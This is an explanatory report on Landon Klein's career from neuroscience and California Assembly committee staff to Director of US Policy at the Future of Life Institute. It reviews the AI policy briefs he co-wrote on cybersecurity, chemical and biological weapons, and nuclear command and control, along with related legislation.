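# Landon Klein: career path to Director of US Policy at the Future of Life Institute

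## How did Landon Klein move from neuroscience into technology policy?

Landon Klein trained as a neuroscientist, worked on technology bills as committee staff in the California State Assembly, and then became Director of US Policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The physicist Max Tegmark co-founded FLI in 2014, and the institute traces its AI policy work to a conference in Puerto Rico the following year. It reached a much wider public in March 2023 with an open letter urging AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to TIME's *Max Tegmark*, including Elon Musk, then an adviser to the institute, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

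The Future of Life Institute's staff profile, *Landon Klein*, lists biology and psychology at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, followed by a PhD in neurosciences at the University of California, San Diego. The Family Online Safety Institute's profile, also titled *Landon Klein*, gives the same facts in nearly the same words. Both probably draw on the same biography, so the second does little to confirm the first. Neither gives dates, and the years of his degrees, the title of his dissertation and the year of his first policy job are unknown.

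### The fellowship

That first job came through the Science & Technology Policy Fellowship of the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), which places scientists with PhDs in state government offices for a year. CCST is a nonpartisan nonprofit created in 1988 at the legislature's request to provide objective advice from the state's scientists and engineers. It launched the fellowship in 2009, modeling it on a federal program run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

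Legislators were not keen at first. Alberts (2025), a biochemist who helped start the programme, recalls with four co-authors that scientists had a reputation in Sacramento for being arrogant and narrow-minded. CCST's first interviews were also much like oral exams on the candidate's research, and a few of the early fellows struggled to settle into an office where priorities changed by the hour and most questions fell outside their field. CCST rebuilt the selection process over the first five years. Selectors now score leadership potential first, then communication and collaboration, commitment to the mission, and ability to benefit from the year. They score scientific and technical ability last, because all serious applicants already have it.

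The CCST fellowship lasts a year. Under the timetable for the 2025 class, fellows needed their doctorates by mid-September 2024, began training in Sacramento on 1 November, learned which office would host them in December and finished at the end of October 2025. The training month covers science communication and how California develops and analyses bills. It is also meant to lower expectations a little, and one former fellow summed up the lesson as "you're not the decisionmaker". After training, fellows have the duties of full-time staff.

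Klein spent his fellowship year with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. His projects there are not on record, but another fellow's work gives some idea of the scope. Sandra Nakagawa, who was placed with the same committee in 2018, worked with its chair, Mark Stone, on an open-access bill that became law, CCST reported when her class left. Klein had moved to a different committee by April 2021, so if his fellowship followed the usual calendar, it ended by autumn 2020.

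This route is not unusual for a neuroscientist. CCST's list of 2024 placements includes three fellows with doctorates in neuroscience or neurobiology. It is also common to stay in policy afterwards. Alberts and the co-authors reported that about 84% of alumni were in policy-related careers in 2024, with 36% still in California state government.

A fellow's influence is harder to measure. In a survey after the programme's first decade, 89% of 67 former fellows said that their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misreading. The figure is likely somewhat high because the fellows were judging their own usefulness, but it does illustrate the service CCST was offering legislators, which was to have someone on hand who could tell when a lobbyist was misusing a study.

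### The Privacy Committee

Klein's next known employer was the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, where he was a consultant, a staff member who analyses bills and advises the committee's members. The earliest dated record of him there is the committee's *Agenda* (2021) for 8 April, which lists him as Senior Consultant under the chair, Ed Chau. Jesse Gabriel took over as chair that June. The committee's *Agenda* (2022) for 19 April and its *Agenda* (2022) for 3 May still list Klein as Senior Consultant.

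Both profiles list his subjects as data privacy, surveillance, cybersecurity, social media and AI. The committee's remit is wider and includes false advertising, charitable solicitations, weights and measures, and oversight of the state's Department of Technology, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*. The hearing of 19 April 2022 had 25 bills on its agenda, including measures on mental health data, firearms advertising to minors, speed cameras, licence-plate readers and school cybersecurity. At a hearing two weeks later, members considered bulk merchandise pallets. The masthead for both hearings lists two consultants, Klein and the Chief Consultant, Nichole Rocha.

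A consultant's main product for each bill is a written analysis. A bill has to get through a policy committee such as this one before the full Assembly votes on it, and members have the analysis in front of them when they decide. Micheli (2023), in *How to Read a California Bill Analysis*, describes the usual contents: existing law, what the bill would change, the author's reasons, earlier attempts at similar legislation, the arguments on each side, and a list of supporters and opponents. The consultant may also comment on policy problems or suggest amendments. Long analyses run past 20 pages. Lobbyists and the public also read them, while each party's caucus prepares a private analysis for its own members.

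*CCST Science Fellows in Training* (Chase, 2017) describes the job from inside the same committee. Jen Chase was a cell biologist on a CCST fellowship who arrived knowing so little about information technology that she kept a spreadsheet of its acronyms. She treated each new bill as a puzzle, working out what it did, what its author wanted it to do, and how it would change current law. Bills are often amended because their effect doesn't match the author's intent, and finding a mismatch means talking to the author's office and to the groups the bill would affect. Chase contrasted this with graduate school, where she had been an expert in one very specific topic. If Klein has written his own account of the change, it is not public, but his training was about as far from his subjects as hers was.

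### Two bills from April 2021

An analysis ends with the name of the person who prepared it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2273 (Wicks)* (2022), on a bill to make online services safer for children by default, ends with Rocha's name. Klein therefore should not get credit for everything the committee produced while he worked there. The two analyses below date from the first month he appears on its staff. They show the kind of work the committee did and should not count as his writing or his opinion.

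Assembly Bill 13 concerned automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to support or replace a human decision about people. Ed Chau, the committee's chair, wrote the bill, and the Greenlining Institute sponsored it. To qualify, a company's bid to sell the state such a system for a high-risk use would have had to include an impact assessment explaining how the system worked, how the company had tested it for bias and which groups it might disadvantage. Within ten days of awarding the contract, the agency would have had to send the Department of Technology its own report, covering the data the system would use, the agency's plan for limiting unequal effects, and whether members of the public could object to the system's results. The department would then have published both documents.

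California could already consider more than the lowest price when buying information technology. Under AB 13, a vendor's efforts against bias would also have counted toward the value of its offer.

In the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021), staff accepted that these systems can speed up public services and may even reduce human bias, but they worried about opacity and cited cases where automation had caused harm. Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud accused some 40,000 people with hardly any human oversight, and fewer than 8% of the charges held up on appeal. In Arkansas, an algorithm for assigning Medicaid benefits wrongly cut them for an estimated 19% of beneficiaries. The courts found that people who lost care could not effectively challenge the decision because nobody could tell them what it was based on.

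The California Chamber of Commerce (2021) led a business coalition against the bill. It welcomed amendments that had narrowed the bill to procurement contracts, but still called it "overbroad and ambiguous" and doubted that contractors could comply. The objection has some force, since the definition of "high-risk" covered any system that affected a person's legal rights, health or economic interests, which would include most systems a government would use. The bill still passed the Assembly, and the Senate Judiciary Committee set it for hearing on 13 July (*AB 13 (Chau)*, 2021).

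This AI policy work concerned systems that sorted benefit claims, and the harm was unfair treatment by an agency. The concerns of FLI's pause letter were quite different, but the worry that officials will act on machine output they cannot check applies to both.

On 22 April, the committee heard Assembly Bill 587, by Jesse Gabriel. The bill would require social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue to post clear terms of service and report every quarter to the state's Attorney General on how they handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The reports would include how many posts users or software had flagged, how many of those the company had acted on, how many people had seen them before it acted, and how often users appealed.

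The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 587 (Gabriel)* (2021) describes the legal limits that help explain why the bill required only reports. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Orders to remove particular content can also conflict with constitutional protections for speech. Earlier state attempts to regulate moderation had failed. AB 587 let companies keep their own rules but required them to disclose those rules and how they applied them.

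Business groups raised two objections. The first was that publishing moderation guidelines and training materials would help spammers and scammers evade moderation. Staff thought this plausible because some of the people attacking these platforms had state backing. But they also noted that disclosing weaknesses is accepted practice in cybersecurity, because outsiders can then help find faults before they become catastrophic. They were undecided about whether disclosure would make the platforms more or less vulnerable. The second objection was that the companies deal with too much content, hundreds of millions of pieces every few months. Staff were less sympathetic to this because firms of that size already analyse such data to improve their products, though they conceded that a report discussing every item individually would be "virtually unreadable".

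The bill passed the Assembly in early June 2021, a day after Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel was announced as the committee's chair, according to his *Bipartisan Measure to Hold Social Media Companies Accountable for Online Hate* (2021). The Senate then made concessions on the points that businesses had pressed. It cut the required reports from four a year to two and dropped the duty to disclose specific guidelines and training materials, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2022). It is impossible to tell whether the committee's analysis influenced these changes, because the companies were making the same case directly.

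The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 587* (2022) on 13 September. A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, according to the California Attorney General's *AB 587*, which also notes a later amendment and a court challenge to the law.

Sometime after May 2022, Klein's title changed to Principal Consultant, presumably a promotion. FLI's profile gives this as his last Assembly post, and he went from there to FLI. By April 2024 he was back before the legislature as an advocate for the institute, testifying on SB 1047, an AI safety bill. CalMatters' *Landon Klein* lists the hearing.

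## What was the FLI post, and when did Klein hold it?

In the summer of 2022 FLI advertised for a Director of US Policy, with applications due by 14 August. Its policy group was growing, and someone on the team was about to leave. Two details date the advertisement to 2022. FLI offered to answer questions in person at EA Global, a conference for people interested in effective altruism, in San Francisco on 29 and 30 July, which fits the 2022 event. It also wanted the new director to comment on two federal documents that were still drafts, and the government published the final versions in January 2023.

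FLI had been hiring for months. That February, *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced five openings across policy, outreach, human resources and operations. FLI had started policy work in the EU only the year before, with a team of two.

### The advertised job

The first duty on the list was to get US states to adopt "future-proofed" AI policy, starting with California and its legislature. FLI didn't define the term, but it presumably meant rules that would still work as AI systems became more capable. The director could live near Washington, near Sacramento or in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLI also wanted a second representative on the other coast, whom the director would hire and manage.

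Much of the remaining work was federal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations on identifying and reducing the risks of their AI systems. FLI wanted the director to collect comments from across its network and make the framework as strong as possible. The director would also talk to federal policymakers about AI ethics and safety, and follow developments such as the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give academic researchers shared computing power and data.

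The post also covered weapons. The Department of Defense was revising its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which sets rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. FLI wanted the director to comment on the revision and track NATO's policy. The director would also maintain relations with the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, and with bodies such as the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits.

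The post covered a lot for one person, and Klein was much better prepared for some of it than for the rest. His committee work had taught him how a bill moves through Sacramento and who tends to oppose it, but neither of his published biographies mentions arms policy, NATO or any job in Washington.

He probably had help with these. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists Anna Hehir as programme manager for autonomous weapons and Hamza Tariq Chaudhry as US Policy Specialist. Chaudhry may have been the second representative FLI had in mind, but that is a guess.

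Klein may have got his job by answering this advertisement. The title is the same and the timing fits, but no source describes how FLI recruited him.

### Who held the post before him

Jared Brown is the obvious candidate. He was FLI's Director of US and International Policy, according to *Jared Brown*, an undated profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had analysed emergency management and homeland security policy for the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, and had worked on homeland security at the Department of Transportation.

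FLI did not name the person who was leaving in 2022, and nothing confirms that it was Brown. Their titles also differ. Brown's covered international policy as well as US policy, while Klein's covered only US policy and Mark Brakel was Director of Policy. If Klein did succeed Brown, he probably took over only part of the job.

### When he started

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's agenda for 28 June 2022 still lists Klein as Senior Consultant. Nichole Rocha, the Chief Consultant, was no longer on the masthead, which left Klein as the only consultant listed. That may explain his promotion to Principal Consultant, which must have come later if the masthead was current.

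The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's agenda for 21 March 2023 lists a new Chief Consultant, Jith Meganathan, and a new Principal Consultant, Julie Salley. Klein had therefore left the Assembly by then, which places his departure within a period of about nine months. Autumn 2022 seems most likely, because the legislature finished its two-year session at the end of August and committees then had few bills to analyse until the new year.

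The date Klein joined FLI is unknown. He had arrived by 10 October 2023, the date of the earliest known FLI paper with his name on it. The institute's profile of him goes straight from the Assembly to FLI, which suggests he started in late 2022 or early 2023, but short biographies often skip gaps of a few months. The start date matters mainly because of the March 2023 pause letter. Klein had probably joined by then, but no source places him at FLI at the time or gives him any part in the letter.

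FLI's staff list for 2023 gives Klein's title as Director of US Policy but doesn't narrow down when he held the post. FLI seems to have written the report containing the list in spring 2024, since it links to a March 2024 newspaper article and describes that April's conferences as upcoming. The list also includes two people with "communications" in their director-level titles and two with "operations", so it may cover everyone who worked at FLI during the year, however briefly.

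### The job in practice

FLI's policy work grew quickly while Klein was there. According to its annual reports, FLI spent about $2.2 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy in 2023 and $5.3 million in 2024, while its total spending rose only from $16.3 million to $17.4 million. The policy figures include Europe and the United Nations, and FLI does not report the US share separately. FLI took in only about $85,000 in new donations in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment, which includes part of a large gift that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. Its director of US policy therefore had little need to worry that year about what donors would think of a bill.

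The job still centred on California, as advertised. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the institute's main US focus that year was SB 1047, the bill on which Klein testified in April. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. FLI took comfort from the bill's broad coalition of supporters, which included labour unions, AI experts and well-known figures from the arts, and predicted that similar efforts would soon succeed.

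SB 1047 also went to Klein's old committee, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* includes the bill and a resolution on the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for AI research and governance that FLI counts among its achievements. Four of the committee's eleven members, including the new chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had already been on it in June 2022, when Klein was its consultant. Those connections were probably of some use to FLI, but there is no record of what he said to any of the four about the bill, and the committee's consultants were new.

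FLI also paid for outside help in Washington, and the 2022 advertisement had made the director responsible for managing it. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists four lobbyists on one engagement, including a former special assistant to the Secretary of Transportation and a former staff assistant to two senators. Klein's absence from the list is weak evidence about his own work, because the list covers a single engagement and federal law does not require employees to register if they spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying.

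### When he left

Klein's profile as director was still on FLI's website in November 2024. This is weak evidence that he still worked there, since organisations often leave old profiles online. FLI's 2024 staff list, which includes Klein as Director of US Policy, is slightly stronger evidence, but he could have left before December if the list covers everyone who worked there during the year.

The best evidence of when Klein's tenure ended is another job advertisement. On 7 December 2024 a job board posted the Future of Life Institute's *Head of U.S. Policy*, with applications due by 22 December. The new head would lead the US policy team and report to the Director of Policy. FLI wanted to fill the post as soon as possible because a new administration was about to take office, and it preferred candidates who could attend a staff retreat in late January. The advertisement doesn't mention Klein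 or a departure. It is more likely that Klein had already left or told FLI he was leaving than that FLI was hiring someone to work above him, because a Head and a Director of US Policy would have had much the same job.

The post changed considerably between the two advertisements, which were little more than two years apart. In 2022 FLI would accept a director who lived in Sacramento and put state law first. By the end of 2024 it preferred Washington, and the new head's tasks included a strategy for how the United States should handle the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The job still covered state policy, now alongside federal policy, and FLI had added the risks of combining AI with biological or nuclear technology. It no longer included work on the NIST framework or the Pentagon directive, presumably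 because the government had finished both documents.

Some of Klein's qualifications would still have counted, because FLI required an advanced degree in policy, law or a relevant technical field and at least five years of experience, and preferred people who had worked for a legislature or lobbied one.

The job went to Michael Kleinman, whose statements are easy to confuse with Klein's because their surnames are similar. He came from Meta's AI policy team and had earlier been Senior Director of Tech and Human Rights at Amnesty International USA, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman*. He is not on the 2024 staff list, so he probably started in 2025. Someone else may have filled in between the two men.

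Kleinman was Head of US Policy by 3 October 2025. Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, welcomed Newsom's signing of SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, as a "landmark moment". After the veto of SB 1047, FLI had predicted this kind of success. Klein had probably been gone for most of a year by the time SB 53 was signed. He may have contributed to the earlier work behind it, but the statement doesn't mention him. Kleinman still held the post in November 2026, when FLI published his statement on the midterm elections.

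The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* did not list Klein in May 2026. By then the institute had 20 people in its policy group and had divided the duties in the 2022 job advertisement among several of them. Dalia Hashad was Chief State Affairs Officer, Jason Van Beek was Chief Government Affairs Officer, and Chaudhry, who had been the US Policy Specialist in Klein's time, led the work on AI and national security.

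Klein's exact departure date, his reasons for leaving and his next employer are unknown. The staff lists show that he held no position at FLI in the spring of 2026, but he could have stayed on in another role for part of 2025.

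## What do the policy briefs signed by Klein argue?

Klein co-wrote three FLI policy briefs with his colleague Hamza Tariq Chaudhry. They cover cybersecurity (10 October 2023), nuclear weapons (14 November 2023), and chemical and biological weapons (27 February 2024). The briefs are a few pages each. In each one, Klein and Chaudhry explain how AI could worsen an existing danger, then give recommendations for the federal government.

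The web version of the Future of Life Institute's brief *Cybersecurity and AI* (2023) lists only the institute as author, while the PDF names Chaudhry and Klein. Chaudhry's name comes first on all three briefs, but the order may simply be alphabetical, and nothing shows who wrote which part.

### Cybersecurity

In *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, Chaudhry and Klein (2023) argued that AI lowers the skill needed to attack critical infrastructure that is now online, including hospitals, power and water supplies, phone networks and banks. They therefore expected more attempted attacks and more attackers, including non-state groups. They also expected language models to improve phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender. A message tailored to a senior official might extract passwords or support blackmail, and one aimed at a rival state's leader might provoke destructive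 "retaliation".

AI companies were also targets. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would get the system without paying to develop it and could remove its safeguards. The authors mentioned a straw poll in which most leading security experts doubted that the top labs could protect themselves, but gave no details. They also worried about AI used for defence. Attackers can corrupt the data such a system learns from, so that it misses intrusions or raises false alarms, and an automated counter-attack might hit an ally or escalate a conflict.

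Chaudhry and Klein proposed six federal measures, three of them specific to cybersecurity. Developers of the most advanced AI would have to meet minimum security standards, as high-risk biology labs and national nuclear laboratories do. The standards would cover staffing, outside evaluation and red-team tests, in which experts attack a system to find its faults. Agencies would address AI in their cybersecurity plans, because the White House's July 2023 plan for implementing its cybersecurity strategy didn't mention AI, although the strategy did. AI would also have to meet binding standards for transparency, predictability and robustness before critical industries could use it for security.

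The rest applied to advanced AI in general. Developers would register large training runs and large acquisitions of computing power, and check who their customers were, as banks must, because the government had no means of tracking who was building these systems or had access to them. They would need a licence, based on an independent audit, before deploying a system, because it is harder to contain after release. They would also face strict liability, paying for harm their systems caused or facilitated even if they had not been careless. Existing law left their liability unclear, and Klein and his co-authors argued that this gave companies little reason to spend money on precautions.

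The liability proposal leaves courts with the hard question of how much a model contributed to an attack that a person planned and carried out, and "facilitate" could cover almost any help. The brief is also rather one-sided about AI in cyber defence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists think tank on a meeting that FLI funded, lists the search for software vulnerabilities among the uses of AI that government should try first.

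### Chemical and biological weapons

*Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) relies heavily on two experiments. In one, part of a Swiss government initiative, a toxicology company tested whether someone could misuse its drug-discovery software. Running on a 2015 Mac, the software produced 40,000 candidate toxins in under six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and thousands of new compounds, most of them missing from government watch lists. In the other, at MIT, students without technical training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to obtain them.

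Neither experiment produced a weapon. The toxins existed only as predictions, and the students had information but no laboratory. The authors replied, in effect, that language models could also help with later steps, for example by deceiving suppliers or hiring people to do separate parts of the work.

Their recommendations included mandatory tests of whether general-purpose models help with chemical weapons, and limits on releasing the weights of models that could discover toxins, since nobody can take published weights back. They also recommended that AI companies keep the most hazardous information out of training data, that agencies update their guidance on risky biological research, and that DNA synthesis companies screen their customers and orders.

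### How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) describes four ways AI could increase nuclear risk. Only one requires a government to put AI into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. The United States uses its NC3 system to direct its nuclear forces. The system has more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). These programmes detect attacks, prepare war plans, connect the president with military commanders and transmit orders. The system must always work when the president gives a valid order and never allow a launch without one.

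Some defence agencies had considered adding AI to reduce human error, but Chaudhry and Klein thought it would introduce errors of its own. These systems learn from examples, but nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, in 1945, when one country had them. It is also nearly impossible to tell how an advanced model reached a conclusion, and missiles arrive within minutes, so there would probably be no time to check it.

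The danger grows if rival powers both do this, which could lead to what the authors called artificial escalation. For example, if one country moves some missile units as a precaution, the other country's AI might classify the move as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher alert. The first country's AI might then count the alert as evidence of hostile intent and recommend a stronger response, which the other system would treat as further evidence. The crisis would get worse with every round, even though each system would mostly be reacting to the other and not to anything a person intended.

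Commanders could break the loop by waiting or by calling the other side. But if they believe the enemy is deciding at machine speed, waiting looks like a way to lose, so they are likely to rely even more on their own system. That leaves less time to talk and makes striking first more attractive.

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision. Chaudhry and Klein thought this was too weak if the person was involved only at the end. People tend to trust machines, so an officer whose system reports an incoming missile is unlikely to disagree. Even a sceptical officer could not inspect the system's reasoning and would have only minutes to find other evidence.

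A lot depends on this claim, and the brief offers little evidence for it. It refers to "studies", but its footnote on people's trust in machines cites a BBC News article. The Federation of American Scientists later described a considerable literature on the problem, including cases of people following a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. However, a background paper for the same project, by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, notes that people sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore useful analysis. Past false alarms also count against the strongest version of the claim. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that technical failures have caused several, and none ended in a launch. People have evidently doubted their instruments before, though those instruments could not generate fluent arguments that their readings were correct.

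The other three routes could raise the risk even if every government kept AI out of NC3. One is better detection of hidden missiles. A country that expects some of its weapons to survive a first strike has no need to fire early, which is why Russia and China put some missiles on mobile launchers. If AI made those launchers easy to find, or if Russia or China merely believed that it had, either country might build more weapons or use them in a crisis before losing them. Some experts at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop hypothesized that China was already expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worried that its forces might not survive.

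Cyberattack is another route. AI could help attackers find unknown flaws in nuclear systems and deceive or blackmail the people who run them, and a failure could spread through connected military networks. The last route is AI-generated disinformation. Leaders might have only minutes to judge a convincing fake video that seemed to signal a nuclear strike, and they might respond as if it were real.

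### What the nuclear brief recommended

Chaudhry and Klein made six recommendations to the United States:

1. Prohibit or very tightly restrict AI in the most dangerous parts of NC3, and require meaningful human control at every step, exercised by people who understand the criteria a system uses.
2. Require meaningful human control by law for any potentially lethal use of force, including with conventional weapons, because a conventional conflict can turn nuclear.
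3. Formally renounce first strikes, and expand crisis hotlines with rival states.
4. Lead on international standards, possibly by advising against AI at critical decision points, while strengthening the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the norms behind the treaty that bans nuclear weapons.
5. Audit, red-team and stress-test military AI before buying it.
6. Fund research on managing AI risks in NC3, including ways to reduce excessive trust in machines, keep decisions at human speed and verify intelligence.

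The second recommendation responded to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, on which FLI had wanted its new director to comment. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The brief objects that officials could interpret this to allow very little judgment, and that later Pentagon leaders could change the directive. A statute would be harder to change, but it would need a workable definition of "meaningful human control", which the brief never quite gives.

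A pledge not to strike first is meant to help people recognize false alarms. If Washington had ruled out a first strike, a rival that received a report of one might doubt it and check before responding. This only works if the rival believes the pledge, and there is no obvious way to verify one. The hotlines seem more dependable because they would be useful whether or not the rival believed the pledge.

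The fifth recommendation resembles the impact assessments in California's Assembly Bill 13, but nothing shows that the idea came from Klein.

The brief ends by calling for auditing and licensing of advanced civilian AI, which FLI also proposed to Congress. It argues that military rules would not stop someone from using a commercial model to spread disinformation or break into command systems. The argument is reasonable, but it makes nuclear risk a reason to regulate much of the AI industry, and the brief has only one paragraph on how that would work.

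### The case that AI will not start a nuclear war

Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. It is the most important decision a leader could make, and political leaders rarely doubt their own judgement. Voters would punish a president who proposed handing the decision to a machine. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to give up control, and in China one man holds the authority to launch.

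Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. AI helps them find and hit thousands of moving targets quickly, but most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

Singer is probably right that leaders won't give up launch authority, but Chaudhry and Klein were worried about a leader who keeps it and bases the decision on what an AI system has reported. Singer's answer is that leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgement. In a crisis lasting minutes, though, they may not have a judgement that is independent of the system. Isabelle Williams makes a similar point in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published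 in September 2026, arguing that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when decision-makers depend on AI assessments or need AI to keep up.

Singer agrees with the brief on more than his title suggests. He takes the dangers of arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons seriously. He reports that AI-made fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, which makes the brief's disinformation scenario more plausible. He also estimates that hypersonic weapons cut the time for assessing an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. He would prioritize limiting those weapons, and he dismisses "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear arms. This is a fair criticism of a rule that covers only the launch itself, but a weaker one of hotlines or stricter testing.

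There is also some reason to think that a state might automate a launch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable, because carrying out such a threat against another nuclear power would otherwise be irrational. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to attack NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. The experiment suggests that such threats might work, but it didn't test whether a government would risk making one.

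The brief's biggest omission is that it does not weigh the errors AI might prevent in NC3 against the ones it might cause. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi argues that such tools could reduce false alarms and identify faulty sensors. Chaudhry and Klein asked for less AI "where safer alternatives are available", which leaves some room for these tools.

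### The launch bill and section 1638

Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck announced a bill on the same subject in April 2023, more than six months before the brief came out. Markey introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the Senate with three co-sponsors, and the three representatives backed it in the House.

The bill would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapon, without meaningful human control, to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. It defined that control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. This restriction is clearer than anything in the brief but narrower, because it doesn't cover AI that only analyses warnings or advises the president. Fox News reported that Markey also offered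 a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The standalone bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023, and ProPublica's page on it lists no major action after that.

Congress did legislate in December 2024, through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section contains no ban, penalty or spending limit, and it doesn't mention meaningful human control. Congress also described AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks, a use that Chaudhry and Klein regarded with suspicion in their brief. The law therefore protects human action at the end of the process, which they had argued was not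 enough.

The advocacy group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop key aspects of the section and led a coalition that included "prominent civil society organizations". The announcement names neither FLI nor Klein. FLI may have been part of the coalition, but there is no evidence that the brief influenced the text.

### NC3 policy in 2025 and 2026

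The new law left most practical questions unanswered. According to the Federation of American Scientists, thirty specialists, some of them from the government, met at a workshop in Washington in February 2025 and knew of no agreed US guidance for deciding where AI belonged in NC3. AI was already part of early warning and signals processing, though much of the system was too old to run newer models. Four of the five major nuclear powers had promised human control over nuclear decisions but had no shared understanding of what this meant in practice. The federation's report recommended turning meaningful human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine. This is close to the brief's recommendation, but FLI paid for the workshop, so the agreement is not independent support.

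Military leaders have meanwhile become more enthusiastic about AI. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to analyzing large data streams, not to launch decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. They also see modest progress in China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

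Participants at a second FLI-funded meeting, in February 2026, concluded that the risk depends on what the AI is used for. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting describes maintenance as a relatively safe use and decision support as a potentially extreme risk. It also recommends barriers to stop a tool approved for one job from gradually being used for a more dangerous one. One panellist defended slowness because the time diplomacy takes gives tensions a chance to ease.

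Congress has moved a little closer to the brief's second recommendation, on conventional weapons. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would keep humans in charge of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. That month the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits on military AI in the final act.

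## What did FLI's US team ask of Congress in Klein's time?

Between October 2023 and June 2024, FLI asked Congress, in an open letter and then a long policy paper, to make developers get a federal licence before releasing the most capable AI models. The letter came from FLI as an organisation and the paper from its US Policy Team, so they show what Klein's office wanted but not what he personally wrote.

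Klein is not known to have discussed these federal proposals in press quotes, on panels or in testimony. His testimony on SB 1047 was to California legislators. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, usually spoke for the institute in Washington.

### The letter with Encode Justice

On 25 October 2023, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, addressed to eight members of Congress, four from each party. The senators were Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who were running a series of Senate forums on AI. The representatives were Anna Eshoo, Michael McCaul, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a sponsor of that year's nuclear launch bill.

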